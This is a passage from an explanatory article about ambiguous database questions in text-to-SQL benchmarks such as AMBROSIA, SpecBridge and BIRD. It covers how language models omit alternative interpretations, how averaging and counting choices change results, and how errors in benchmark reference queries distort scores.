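| Vagueness | 35.6 | 69.4 | 4.6 |

If the model had found one interpretation per question, its recall would have been about 45.2% on scope questions (half of 90.4%) and 12.0% on attachment questions (half of 24.0%), which is close to its actual recall. Vague questions have three interpretations, so the corresponding figure is a third of 69.4%, or 23.1%. The model's actual recall was higher, which suggests that it often found two of the three. For example, when asked to list articles with their editors and authors, it wrote one query for the managing editor and another for the copy editor. It missed only the interpretation that shows both editors in one table, so the answer gets no credit under AllFound, even though a user could get the same information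 from the two queries.

The AllFound figures by type, weighted by the number of questions, average about 2.7%, while the reported overall figure is 1.9%. Both are very low, but the discrepancy is a reason not to give much weight to gaps of one or two points between models.

### More queries, but the same interpretation

Llama 3 70B scored low even though it wrote an average of 2.4 different queries for an ambiguous question. It wrote almost as many, 2.3, for an unambiguous one. When Saparina and Lapata ran the queries, they got an average of 2.0 different results for ambiguous questions and 1.7 for unambiguous ones. The number of queries is therefore a poor indication of whether the model had recognised an ambiguity.

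AMBROSIA also gave the model a question and its database and asked whether the question was ambiguous. The model was right about 81.2% of the ambiguous questions but only 26.1% of the unambiguous ones, which means it called about three quarters of the clear questions ambiguous. A system that used these answers to decide when to ask for clarification would ask about most questions, including clear ones.

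Many of the additional queries were variants of the first. For the question "What kind of crop does each farm offer?", the model returned two queries that differed only in whether they removed duplicate rows. Both listed each farm's crops, and neither looked for crops common to all the farms. In a sample of 50 failures, Saparina and Lapata found such variants in 34%, including some for unambiguous questions. Other failures were unrelated to ambiguity. Queries used the wrong columns in 29% of the sample and had errors in filters or joins in 17%.

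### Which interpretation models prefer

Saparina and Lapata examined which interpretations Llama 3 70B favoured on the ambiguous questions for which it had written at least one correct query. On scope questions, 83.5% of its correct interpretations were distributive, meaning that they treated each gym or farm separately. On attachment questions, 98.2% had high attachment. With beam search, the shares were 81.4% and 97.3%, so the preferences don't depend on the instruction to list several queries.

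On vague questions with three interpretations, 83.5% of the correct queries covered only one of the two possible things, such as the bank or the branch, and the rest covered both. Two of the three interpretations cover only one thing, so a model with no preference would choose one of them about 67% of the time. Saparina and Lapata call the result a clear bias, but compared with that baseline it is much weaker than the bias for attachment. With beam search, the share was only 74.3%.

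Preferring one interpretation can be reasonable, because a model that can give only one answer should choose the most likely meaning. Most people who ask what each gym offers probably want the classes gym by gym. AMBROSIA has no data on how often people mean each interpretation, but the results show that the errors would be systematic. Someone who wanted all the screenwriters but only the work-for-hire editors would almost always get the wrong list from this model, and asking again would rarely help.

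### Why attachment scores are hard to interpret

Llama 3 70B had only 24.0% recall on the unambiguous attachment questions, where the wording specifies which people the condition applies to. A low score on the ambiguous versions therefore reflects both weak SQL and missed ambiguity, and the score alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

Saparina and Lapata attribute the weak SQL to the complexity of the queries, which often need `UNION`, and to the variety of database layouts. Depending on the layout, screenwriters and editors may have separate tables or be columns in the same table. Models often wrote a separate query for each group when the reference query put both in one list. The researchers added "Show the results in one table" to every attachment question to prevent this, but 17% of the sampled failures still lacked the `UNION`.

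Extra columns also caused errors. One unambiguous request was for all youth hostels, and for hotels only if they have rooms priced at 50. The model combined the two groups in one query but returned the location and accommodation type as well as the name. The reference query returns only names, so the answer was wrong under AMBROSIA's rules. Many users would hardly mind the extra columns, and such mistakes are unrelated to how a model handles ambiguity.

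The scope questions are better evidence that the model misses ambiguity. It answered 90.4% of the unambiguous versions correctly but found both interpretations of only 2.9% of the ambiguous questions. Difficulty writing SQL can explain little of that difference. The 98.2% preference for high attachment also calls for some caution, because it comes from the small share of attachment questions for which the model wrote any correct query.

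### Do examples in the prompt help?

Giving the models one worked example, with an ambiguous question, its interpretations and their queries, made only a small difference. Recall on ambiguous questions rose from 30.7% to 32.4% for Llama 3 70B and from 27.1% to 31.3% for GPT-4o. AllFound rose from 1.9% to 3.7% for Llama 3 70B and from 0.4% to 4.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also returned more wrong queries for clear questions, and its precision on them fell from 59.6% to 53.1%.

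Giving Llama 3 70B more than three examples did not reliably improve its performance, because results varied too much with the choice of examples. Adding examples of one type of ambiguity improved results on that type but could worsen them on the others. A prompt with a definition and an example of each of the three types reached 35.0% recall and 3.0% AllFound. Saparina and Lapata treat this as an upper bound, since nobody can supply examples of every ambiguity that users might produce.

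Hu and colleagues later found a much larger effect in a different test. They let models question a simulated user before writing a final query, and measured execution accuracy on 400 AMBROSIA examples. Describing the benchmark's ambiguity types to the models raised the accuracy of o4-mini from 52.3% to 80.0% and that of GPT-4.1 from 48.8% to 63.3%. On ARCS, a description of that benchmark's own types raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 42.4% to 46.3%, and GPT-4.1's fell slightly. AMBROSIA is evidently difficult for these models partly because they aren't told what to look for. Since it has only three types of ambiguity, a developer could get a high score by tuning a system to those three without making it much better at handling others.

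### Small databases and clear names

The databases are tiny, averaging three to five rows per table. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) presents a visual tool for clarifying database questions and uses five AMBROSIA questions in a user study. It describes databases of around five tables, each with fewer than ten rows and columns. It found the vague questions fairly basic, since the ambiguity was mostly about which column to use, and considered scope and attachment harder.

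AMBROSIA's databases are small enough that Saparina and Lapata could put the whole database in the prompt. A model could use the rows to determine that every gym offers yoga, so the collective interpretation has an answer. A company database may have millions of rows, which would not fit in a prompt and might include data that the company can't share with a model provider. The system would have to select rows to read before it could check whether two interpretations give different results. Saparina and Lapata therefore describe their results as an upper bound on performance with ambiguous questions.

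The generated databases also have clear names, while real databases are often incomplete or full of abbreviations. A column called `ctr_tp` would make the data ambiguous even if the question were clear. The people who wrote the questions knew about databases, and some of their unambiguous versions are unnatural or mention tables and columns directly. This could make those versions easier than ordinary users' requests and exaggerate the gap between clear and ambiguous questions.

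The prompt also rules out explanations. A model could warn the user by returning one query and adding that the contract condition might apply only to the editors, but that note would break the benchmark's instructions, and the scoring ignores it. AllFound therefore measures whether a model gives every answer as SQL. A model with a low score might still tell a user about the ambiguity in a normal conversation.

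Newer models do much better with the 2024 prompt, but they still miss at least one interpretation of most questions. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned every interpretation for 26 of 90 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions (29%) and GPT-6 Sol did so for 18 (20%).

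## When a model gives one interpretation, could it have computed the others?

A model that returns only one of two valid queries may be unable to write the other, or may be able to but leave it out. AMBROSIA scores both cases the same. A model that can't write the query has to get better at SQL, whereas a new prompt or procedure might be enough for one that can. Xu and colleagues developed SpecBridge, a method for building controlled tests, to tell these cases apart. On their tests, the models could compute most of the interpretations they left out.

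### One request in three versions

SpecBridge tests choices about how to calculate a figure, such as "the average rental price per day" for a group of films. Suppose there are two films that each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Interpretation A works out each film's daily price and averages the results, which gives (6/2 + 6/6) / 2 = 2.00 dollars a day. Interpretation B divides the average price by the average rental period, which gives 6 / 4 = 1.50 dollars a day. The difference in SQL is small:

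```sql
AVG(rental_rate / rental_duration)         -- interpretation A
AVG(rental_rate) / AVG(rental_duration)    -- interpretation B
```

B is also an average of the daily prices, but it weights each film by its number of rental days: (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 8 = 1.50. The two interpretations give the same result if all the films have the same rental period. Someone comparing film prices might want A, while a shop estimating its income per rental day might want B.

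On `sakila_1`, a film-rental database from Spider, the choice between A and B changes how film ratings rank by daily price. Under A, the daily price is 0.668 for films rated G, 0.642 for PG and 0.662 for R. Under B, it is 0.597, 0.600 and 0.616. Of these three ratings, G has the highest price under A and the lowest under B.

SpecBridge gives a model three versions of the request, all with the same prompt:

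| Request | Interpretations that fit | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Specific request for A | Only A | The mean of the films' separate daily prices |
| Specific request for B | Only B | The average price divided by the average rental period |
| Open request | Both | The "average rental price per day" |

The full request also asks, in the same words each time, for the average replacement cost and a comparison with the other ratings. Xu and colleagues call the three requests and their two reference queries a "request set".

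The models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. All four answered the open film request with A. Haiku and Sol didn't mention the choice. Luna's response described the calculation as open but gave no second figure. Only Sonnet both mentioned the choice and returned B as well.

### Failing to compute, failing to report and false alarms

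A specific request states every step of the calculation, so it has only one correct result. If a model gets it wrong, it has failed to compute that interpretation. If the model answers both specific requests correctly but returns only A for the open request, it has failed to report B. Only one phrase changes between the requests, so the difficulty of the rest of the request can't explain the omission.

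A false alarm is a case where a model mentions a choice of interpretation that a specific request has already settled. Counting false alarms prevents a model from scoring well by attaching alternatives to every answer, as it could under AmbiQT's coverage measure.

The researchers prompt the model to write a query, briefly state any important assumption that the request leaves unsettled, and write queries for other interpretations the request supports. They also tell it not to invent alternatives. The model can return one main query and up to two more. The researchers run all of them and compare the results with the two references. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the explanation without knowing which model wrote it and judges whether it says the choice is open.

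### Building the request sets

Xu and colleagues looked for realistic ambiguities in questions that models had failed on Spider and on BIRD, a benchmark with larger databases and notes of outside knowledge. To find failures caused by the wording, they used a program to translate each reference query into an exact description of its steps. If a model failed on the original question but succeeded with the description, it could write the SQL and the question was probably unclear. For example, one BIRD question about which active district has "the highest average score in Reading" could mean the district with the best single school or the best average across its schools.

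The original questions often leave out other requirements too, so they would make poor specific requests. The researchers therefore had a program generate new queries, most with several dependent steps, on 12 unmodified databases from Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, LiveSQLBench. Opus edited each query to produce a second interpretation, and code checked that the two results differed. Opus then wrote the three requests from a plan that listed their shared requirements and the one choice that separated them. In a trial with 60 tasks, 52 drafts written from a plan kept the shared requirements intact, compared with 32 written without one.

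Of the resulting sets, 307 passed checks by code and by two reviewer models, Opus and Sonnet. Two of the authors then read them without seeing any test results and kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either interpretation. For example, they rejected all 17 sets about date ranges because the requests said "between", which includes both end dates in SQL and in nearly all benchmark references. Finally, they dropped the types of choice on which benchmark references almost always agree. This left 204 sets:

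| Choice | Sets | Example of an open request, shortened | The two interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of averaging | 61 | How far are a country's average constructor wins above or below the average country's? | Each race counts equally (0.039 above) or each standings record does (0.038 below) |
| Unit of counting | 47 | How many attendees does each event status have? | Attendance entries (297 for one status) or different members (30) |
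| Cutoff | 42 | What is the average total of the higher-value invoices, with 3.98 as the cutoff? | Invoices of exactly 3.98 count or they don't |
| Missing values | 29 | Which drivers have the most qualifying entries compared with the average driver? | The average leaves out drivers with no entries (a ratio of 4.1 for one driver) or counts them as zero (22.6) |
| Ties | 24 | What are the top 10 films by number of copies? | Exactly 10 films or every film that has at least as many copies as the tenth (72) |
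| Negation | 1 | Which invoices have transactions without the type "Payment"? | Invoices with no payment (4) or with at least one transaction of another type (7) |

### Most of the missing interpretations were computable

The models answered the specific requests correctly in 80 to 98% of the sets. When they could query the database before answering, Sonnet got 396 of the 408 specific requests right and Sol got 395.

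They did much worse on the open requests. Among the sets in which a model answered both specific requests correctly, the share of open requests for which it returned both interpretations was:

| Model | Both interpretations returned |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

The larger model in each family therefore returned both interpretations about two or three times as often as the smaller one. But even Sonnet left one out in about 40% of the sets where it could compute both.

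The results are similar for the omissions alone. In 72 to 94% of the sets where a model missed an interpretation, it computed that interpretation correctly when asked for it alone. These percentages are close to the models' overall accuracy on specific requests, which suggests that the missing interpretations were not much harder to compute than the others.

The most common outcome for Haiku and Luna was to give one interpretation without mentioning the other, even though they could compute both. This was the second most common outcome for Sonnet and Sol. The choice always affected the answer, because the two interpretations return different rows in 98 of the 204 sets and the same rows with different values in the other 106.

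Asking for an explanation along with the SQL does not seem to have distracted the models. When Xu and colleagues asked for SQL alone, each model's number of correct answers to specific requests changed by at most nine out of 204. When they asked for several SQL-only answers, the models rarely gave the second interpretation either.

### Being able to compute an interpretation is not the same as noticing it

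The term "failure to report" suggests that the model computed the other interpretation and left it out of its answer. Xu and colleagues make this claim when they conclude that the models "already hold the other interpretation". But a specific request states which calculation to perform, so a correct answer shows only that the model can write the query once somebody has described it. The model might not have computed that interpretation when it answered the open request. Failing to compute an interpretation and failing to report it could need different remedies, because a prompt to mention alternatives helps only if the model can produce them.

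Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested recognition more directly, using general-knowledge questions instead of databases. One ambiguous question was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. They gave 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions normally, the models nearly always answered. The Claude models included clarifying questions most often, but in at most about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

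Su and Cardie conclude that models can often detect that a question is ambiguous even when their answers don't show it. Their results support this only in part, because most of the models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones. A model that labels most questions ambiguous will be right about most of the ambiguous ones even if it can't distinguish them from clear ones. SpecBridge avoids this problem by requiring a correct query for each interpretation, but it can't show whether a model that doesn't flag an ambiguity had detected it.

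### Naming the choice without giving the other answer

In 38 to 70% of all sets, the models' output mentioned that the choice was open. This is more useful than leaving it out, since the user learns that the figure depends on an assumption. But the user still has to ask for the other figure and doesn't know whether the difference is large enough to matter.

Xu and colleagues examined the sets in which a model named the choice and could compute both interpretations. Individual models still returned only one interpretation in 10 to 65% of these sets, and Luna did so most often. These cases are the best evidence of a failure to report in the narrow sense, because the model had clearly noticed the choice and could have written the second query.

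One request about baseball awards was for players' average points by country of death. Some players have no country of death recorded, so the result has eight rows if the query puts them in their own group and seven if it leaves them out. The responses from Haiku, Sonnet and Luna all mentioned this choice, but none included both tables.

When a model stated its interpretation, the statement matched its SQL in 99 to 100% of responses. Users can therefore usually trust the explanation to describe what the query does, but it may not mention that the request had other possible interpretations.

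### Why ties and counts go unreported

The results varied widely by type of choice. Sonnet returned both interpretations for 68% of the sets about the level of averaging but only 43% of those about the unit of counting. On ties, Sonnet could compute both interpretations in 22 sets but returned both in only one. No other model returned both in more than one set about ties.

Cutoffs were much easier. The four models could compute both interpretations of a cutoff in 159 cases, and they returned both in 115 of them (72%). Most of these requests gave a number "as the cutoff" without saying "above" or "at least", so the wording drew attention to what was missing. Cutoffs make up a fifth of the request sets, so they raise the overall averages considerably. Haiku returned both interpretations for 33 of the 41 cutoff sets (80%) where it could compute both, compared with 31% overall.

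Xu and colleagues suggest that ties and counts go unreported because the choice is hidden in the SQL. A request for the top ten films doesn't mention ties, but the usual query ends with `LIMIT 10`, which cuts the list after ten rows even if the eleventh film has as many copies as the tenth. Similarly, the word "attendees" doesn't indicate that a join will list a member once for every event they attended.

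An independent test supports this explanation. Liu and Erdelt (2026), in *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, asked models to list every ambiguity in 300 tasks from BIRD-INTERACT. Three open-weight models found 85 to 92% of the ambiguities in what the user wanted, such as vague terms, but only 28 to 32% of those in how to write the query. They found 17 to 23% of the ambiguities about missing values and 20 to 38% of those about join type. When the models first wrote ten different queries and compared them, they found 40 to 86% of the join ambiguities. At least for joins, a model is more likely to notice the choice when it has several queries to compare. Liu and Erdelt had almost no tasks about ranking, so their evidence on ties is indirect.

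The poor results on ties may have two further causes. In the main test, the models saw the schema and documentation but couldn't query the database to check for tied rows. Also, "top 10" normally means ten items. If ties are a matter of convention, as in ARCS, returning exactly ten rows is reasonable, and a short warning about ties would be enough.

Sonnet sometimes gave such a warning. In two published examples, about the top ten bank districts and the top ten members of a student club, it returned one list and said that ties could be treated in more than one way. The other three models returned one list without comment. The score of one in 22 therefore exaggerates how often Sonnet's users would be unaware of a possible tie.

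### False alarms were rare

Each model gave 204 responses to specific requests, and none of the alternative queries in them returned the interpretation that the request had ruled out. No model treated the settled choice as open in more than one response. Sonnet did so once, on a request that said to drop any districts tied with the tenth.

This contrasts sharply with the 2024 results on AMBROSIA, where Llama 3 70B classified about three quarters of the clear questions as ambiguous. The tests differ, since Saparina and Lapata asked that model for a yes-or-no judgement, while SpecBridge examines what a model adds to an ordinary answer. Still, the low number of false alarms suggests that these models could report more open choices without bothering users about settled ones.

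However, the count of false alarms covers only the choice that a request set was built to test. The models offered alternatives on other matters in 4 to 20 of the 204 responses (up to about 10%). Some of these may have been useful and others a nuisance, but none counted as a false alarm.

### On AMBROSIA, inability explains more

The same comparison is possible on AMBROSIA, which has an unambiguous question for each interpretation. Xu and colleagues ran the four models on 120 of its ambiguous questions, then used the unambiguous versions to ask for each interpretation a model had missed. The models computed 49 to 66% of these. They failed on the other 34 to 51% even with clear wording, compared with 6 to 28% on the request sets.

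The attachment questions probably contribute to this, since Llama 3 70B had trouble even with their unambiguous versions. But they can't fully explain it, because the models computed only 48 to 56% of the interpretations they missed on the vague questions.

AMBROSIA's strictness about extra columns may also explain some of the apparent inability. SpecBridge's specific requests state the required output, so a wrong answer there is better evidence that the model couldn't do the calculation.

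Making models better at writing SQL would not by itself solve the problem on AMBROSIA either. Even when a model answered every unambiguous version of a question correctly, it returned all the interpretations of the ambiguous version only 12 to 28% of the time. Saparina and Lapata observed in 2025 that models tend to give only their preferred interpretations. The new comparison shows that this happens even when the models can write the other queries.

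### How reliable are the SpecBridge results?

The work is a preprint, but Xu and colleagues have released the request sets, their verdicts and all the models' responses, so other researchers can check the scores. The main result does not depend on the authors' selection of sets. Without the human review, the models returned both interpretations in 11 to 48% of the sets they could compute, which is lower than in the final selection.

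The heavy use of Claude models is a more serious concern. Opus wrote the request sets, and Sonnet, one of the models under test, helped to review them. A set passed only if at least one of the two reviewers accepted both interpretations of the open request, so the selection may favour ambiguities that Sonnet can recognise. To check for an advantage, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol rewrite the open requests in 60 randomly chosen sets, and no model's rate of returning both interpretations changed significantly. This is good evidence that Opus's wording didn't matter much, but the 60 sets had already passed the Claude review. Any remaining bias could explain part of Sonnet's lead over Sol, but not why all four models left out so many interpretations.

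Opus also judged the explanations. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of language models as judges, cites research in which judges preferred answers from their own model family. Xu and colleagues found no sign that Opus did so. Opus recognised that the choice was open in 96 to 100% of the responses that returned both interpretations, and among responses with only one, it gave credit most often to Luna, an OpenAI model. Neither check compares Opus's verdicts with those of human readers. The 38 to 70% for naming the choice is therefore less certain than the results for returned queries, which come from running the SQL.

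Each set also has only two reference interpretations. If a request has a third, a model that returns both references gets full credit for an incomplete answer, so the true share of complete answers may be lower than reported. But a model that returns A and a valid third interpretation counts as having missed B, although it has shown the user an alternative. The test doesn't include requests that leave two calculations open at once, which could have four different answers.

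Finally, the prompt invited the models to state assumptions and offer alternatives. People using a database assistant seldom add such an instruction, so in ordinary use models could more often choose an interpretation without saying so, unless the developer has included one. The generated requests are also longer and more complex than many everyday questions, and a model might more easily notice an ambiguity in a short question with only one calculation.

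## Why does an answer based on the wrong interpretation look right?

When a system chooses an interpretation of an ambiguous request without telling the user, a wrong choice is hard to spot because the query still correctly answers one possible meaning of the request. The query runs without errors and returns the kind of value the user expected, and the usual checks test for other faults.

One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction in which the partner's bank was AB. To answer it, a query joins each account to its transactions, which gives one row per transaction. An account with forty such transactions therefore fills forty rows. The two interpretations differ by one word in the SQL, shown here in simplified form:

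```sql
COUNT(account_id)            -- counts every row: 2,260
COUNT(DISTINCT account_id)   -- counts each account once: 55
```

Xu and colleagues ran both versions and found that BIRD's reference query counts the rows. A user who receives 2,260 gets a whole number, as expected for a "how many" question, and would suspect a problem only if they knew roughly how many accounts the region has. The missing `DISTINCT` would reveal the choice, but many users don't read the SQL. For them, a failed query does less harm than a wrong answer, because they can see that it failed.

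### Why automatic checks let it through

A database can check a query's syntax and whether its columns exist, but it has no access to the request. Many text-to-SQL systems run a draft query and return any error message or output to the model for repair. In *NL2SQLBench*, Hou, Pei and colleagues (2026) reviewed such systems and concluded that this step can fix syntax and missing tables but "cannot resolve silent semantic mismatches". If a query based on the wrong interpretation returns a number such as 2,260, the model has no obvious reason to revise it.

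Other systems write several queries and keep the most common result. This removes random errors, but if most of the queries count rows, the system still returns the row count.

Researchers have also built detectors that flag queries which run but give a wrong result. Xu and colleagues argue, without having run any detectors, that these also miss cases where the model silently chooses one interpretation, because the SQL is correct for that interpretation. A detector trained on a benchmark with one reference per question might instead reject a valid query because it follows the other interpretation. In either case, the user would not learn from the detector that the request had two interpretations.

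### Removing duplicates from a list

The same thing happens in ordinary code. A request to "remove duplicates from a list" is ambiguous in the same way as the request to delete "repeating" connections that Jia and colleagues describe. In Python, the two programs are:

```python
def keep_one_copy(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))

def drop_repeated_values(items):
    return [x for x in items if items.count(x) == 1]
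```

Given `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, the first program returns `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and the second returns `[1, 3, 4]`. Neither output contains duplicates, so both programs pass a test that only checks for duplicates. A test on `[1, 2, 3]` doesn't distinguish them either, because both return that list unchanged.

A test can distinguish the programs only if its input contains a repeated value and it checks which values remain. But whoever writes the expected output has to choose an interpretation, and a programmer who hasn't noticed the ambiguity will probably write the output they already had in mind.

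### An averaging choice in a study of public debt

People make such choices by hand too. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", a study of 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They reported that growth averaged −0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP, compared with 2.8% or more at lower levels of debt. The US House of Representatives passed a 2013 budget plan that cited the paper as its only evidence on the effects of high debt.

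Xu and colleagues use Reinhart and Rogoff's study to show how a calculation choice can affect a published finding. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged growth within each country, then across countries. In an invented example, one country has ten high-debt years with 3% growth and another has a single high-debt year with −5%. Average growth is (3 − 5) / 2 = −1% if each country counts equally, as in their method, but (10 × 3 − 5) / 11, or about 2.3%, if each year counts equally.

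*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) repeated the calculation and found three problems, including the averaging. The spreadsheet also had coding errors, and the analysis left out several years just after the Second World War in which Australia, Canada and New Zealand had high debt. With all three problems corrected, growth in the high-debt group was 2.2% a year, so the difference between −0.1% and 2.2% doesn't show how much the averaging mattered by itself.

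The problems also made each other worse, as in New Zealand's case. Its growth rates in the four missing years were 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%, an average of 5.1%. Without those years, New Zealand had only one year in the high-debt group, and averaging by country gave that year as much weight as decades of data from another country.

Reinhart and Rogoff's coding error is wrong under any interpretation, but their averaging method is open to argument, because "average growth in high-debt countries" can reasonably give equal weight to countries or to years. According to Pollin (2014), in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*, they admitted the coding error but called it minor, and they "adamantly" denied the other charges. Pollin is a party to the dispute, but here he quotes their published replies.

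Readers of the 2010 paper could not have told from the published numbers whether its results were right. Herndon and colleagues failed to reproduce the results from the data that Reinhart and Rogoff had posted online. They identified the three problems only in 2013, after Reinhart sent them the working spreadsheet. A text-to-SQL user can at least read the query, if they know SQL.

Which cases to include can matter as much as how to average them. In another example that Xu and colleagues collected, four methods of measuring hospital death rates started from the same 2.5 million discharges but included between 28% and 95% of them. Twelve of the 28 hospitals with more deaths than expected under one method had fewer than expected under another.

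### What a single reference hides

When a benchmark stores only one reference query for a question with two interpretations, its scores don't show that the other interpretation exists. To find out how often this affects BIRD, Xu and colleagues looked for questions in BIRD's development set where neither the wording nor the benchmark's notes settle a choice such as how to treat ties. They then edited each reference query to follow the other interpretation and ran both versions.

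Of 664 such questions, 156 (23%) had a different answer under the other interpretation. Those 156 are about one in ten of all BIRD development questions. For the other 508, both queries return the same result, as in the test on `[1, 2, 3]`, so you can't tell from the score which interpretation a model used. The results could differ once the data change.

Choices about counting changed the answers most, often by more than half of the value. Ties changed about a quarter of the answers. These are some of the questions for which all four models that Xu and colleagues tested gave an answer that BIRD scores as wrong:

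| Question, shortened | BIRD's reference | The models' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the tallest superhero? | 1 hero | 2 tied heroes |
| Which cards in the set Coldsnap have the highest converted mana cost? | 1 card | 12 tied cards |
| How many of the banned cards are white border? | 258 rows | 89 cards |
| How many patients diagnosed with SJS have a normal level of total protein? | 780 laboratory records | 37 patients |

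The researchers put 137 questions of this kind to the four models, and two of them checked whether each edited query was a valid interpretation. The edited query was valid for 79 questions, which gives 316 answers. Judged only against BIRD's reference queries, 80 answers (25%) were correct. Of the 236 wrong answers, 99 matched the edited query, so accepting both interpretations raised accuracy to 57%. The remaining 137 answers matched neither query.

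These percentages apply only to questions chosen because the interpretation changes the answer, so they don't mean that BIRD underestimates accuracy by 32 points overall. In addition, 68 of the 99 answers come from only 17 questions, for which all four models gave the other interpretation.

The wording of BIRD questions causes many more failures than these choices do. On 100 other BIRD questions, the models got 49 to 74% right as worded, but 96 to 100% when given an exact description of each step in the reference query. The description also specifies details such as which columns to display, so the gap is an upper limit on the effect of ambiguity. The causes were hard to separate. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each assigned a cause to these failures, they agreed on only 53%. Opus attributed 16 failures to an open choice, and Sol 35.

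### The right answer depends on who wrote the question

Benchmark authors follow unstated conventions, and for most choices these conventions agree. On missing values, for example, every group of authors chose the same interpretation in at least 91% of the questions that left the choice open.

Ties and counting are the exceptions. When a question asks for a highest or lowest value, the references written for BIRD and Spider return a single row over 90% of the time, even if several rows tie. Spider also contains questions from older data sets. In Geo and Restaurants, two of these sets, only 21 of 247 references return a single row. For counts that involve a join, BIRD's references usually count every row, as in the North Bohemia example, but none of the 39 references from the older Academic, IMDB and Yelp sets do.

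A system that always returns one row for "the highest" would do well on most of Spider and badly on the imported questions, although the wording is equivalent. A developer who adds a benchmark's training examples to the prompt may also unintentionally pass on its authors' convention, because each group of authors follows the same convention in its training and development questions.

Users can't rely on models to follow one convention either. On the SpecBridge requests about ties and counting, 76 to 91% of the main answers that matched one of the two interpretations followed the usual benchmark convention, depending on the model. On BIRD's tie and counting questions, 90 answers matched the unconventional interpretation and 37 matched the reference.

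### Ambiguous question or faulty reference?

The North Bohemia question asks for accounts, so arguably 55 is the only correct answer and BIRD's reference is wrong. Xu and colleagues treat the choice as open because the question lacks a word such as "distinct". But in their own collection of choices behind model failures, the reviewer models classified 27 of the 34 choices about counting as already settled by the wording. Part of the rise from 25% to 57% therefore probably comes from faulty references. Ties are more plausibly ambiguous, since a person who asks for the tallest superhero may want one name or everyone who shares the record.

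Other researchers have looked for faulty references directly. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited 498 examples from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development questions, and 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider with much longer queries. They sorted the errors into four classes, and an example can belong to several:

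| Class | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't follow the logic of the question | 77 | 37 |
| Query reflects a misunderstanding of the data or schema | 152 | 44 |
| Query or notes rely on wrong domain knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| Question is ambiguous or the output format is unclear | 78 | 18 |
| Examples with at least one error | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

Only the fourth class concerns ambiguity, and it is broader than AMBROSIA's definition, which excludes ambiguity about the output format. At least seven of the 18 cases in Spider 2.0-Snow involve an unstated requirement to strip quotation marks from the results. A question in BIRD about the "doctor's diagnosis" is a clearer case because two tables have a diagnosis column.

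The other classes contain plain mistakes, but these queries also run and return plausible results. One BIRD note defines grades 1 through 12 as "K-12", which includes kindergarten, so the reference query uses an enrolment figure that is too high. A Spider 2.0-Snow query swaps latitude and longitude, so it searches for weather in the wrong place.

A question can be ambiguous and also have a faulty reference query. One BIRD question asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time on the third lap. It is ambiguous because the race took place in many years and because the answer could be a name or an identifier. The reference query is wrong because it sorts the times as text, which puts a lap of 11 minutes before one of 2 minutes. The original data had no times that would reveal the mistake, so Jin and Zhu added an 11-minute lap to the database when they corrected the example.

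Audits differ on what counts as an ambiguity rather than an error. Jin and Zhu class a count that fails to remove repeated rows as a misunderstanding of the data, while Xu and colleagues often treat the same pattern as an open choice. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) class a reference query that returns only one of several tied accounts as incorrect SQL. They put only 14 of their 166 faulty BIRD examples under "query ambiguity". However, they found 109 of the 166 by looking for examples in which BIRD's maintainers had changed the SQL but not the question, and this method favours errors in the SQL.

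The total error rates vary as well. Zhou and colleagues found errors in 34% of 200 randomly chosen BIRD questions and estimate rates of 37% for BIRD's whole development set and 27% for Spider's. In *MCI-SQL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) corrected 412 BIRD development examples by hand, about 27% of the set. The rate in Jin and Zhu's audit may be higher partly because the human reviewers began with error reports from an AI agent and then searched for similar cases. Jin and Zhu also audited the August 2025 version of Spider 2.0-Snow, before its maintainers updated the reference queries that October. BIRD's maintainers released an update in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors in Zhou and colleagues' random sample remained.

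Even the lower estimates are large enough to affect comparisons between systems. Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while others moved by as many as nine places. With only 100 questions, some rankings depend on a few answers, but CHESS's 19-point gain is hard to dismiss.

Even with an automatic audit, someone still has to tell the two faults apart. SALUS, which Zhou and colleagues built, treats disagreement between a reference query and the queries of four language models as evidence that the reference is wrong. It flagged all 14 ambiguous examples. But the models' queries can also agree because they share an interpretation, as they did on the 17 BIRD questions. A flag can show that a question needs attention, but a person must decide whether to correct the reference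 query or add a second one.

### Is one reference per question good enough?

Zhou and colleagues defend the usual design of one reference answer per question. An analyst may accept several answers if they are useful, but they argue that a benchmark needs a fixed answer to each question so that it can judge all systems automatically and by the same standard. A single reference also takes less work, because each further interpretation needs its own query, and the audits suggest that writing even one correct query per question is difficult.

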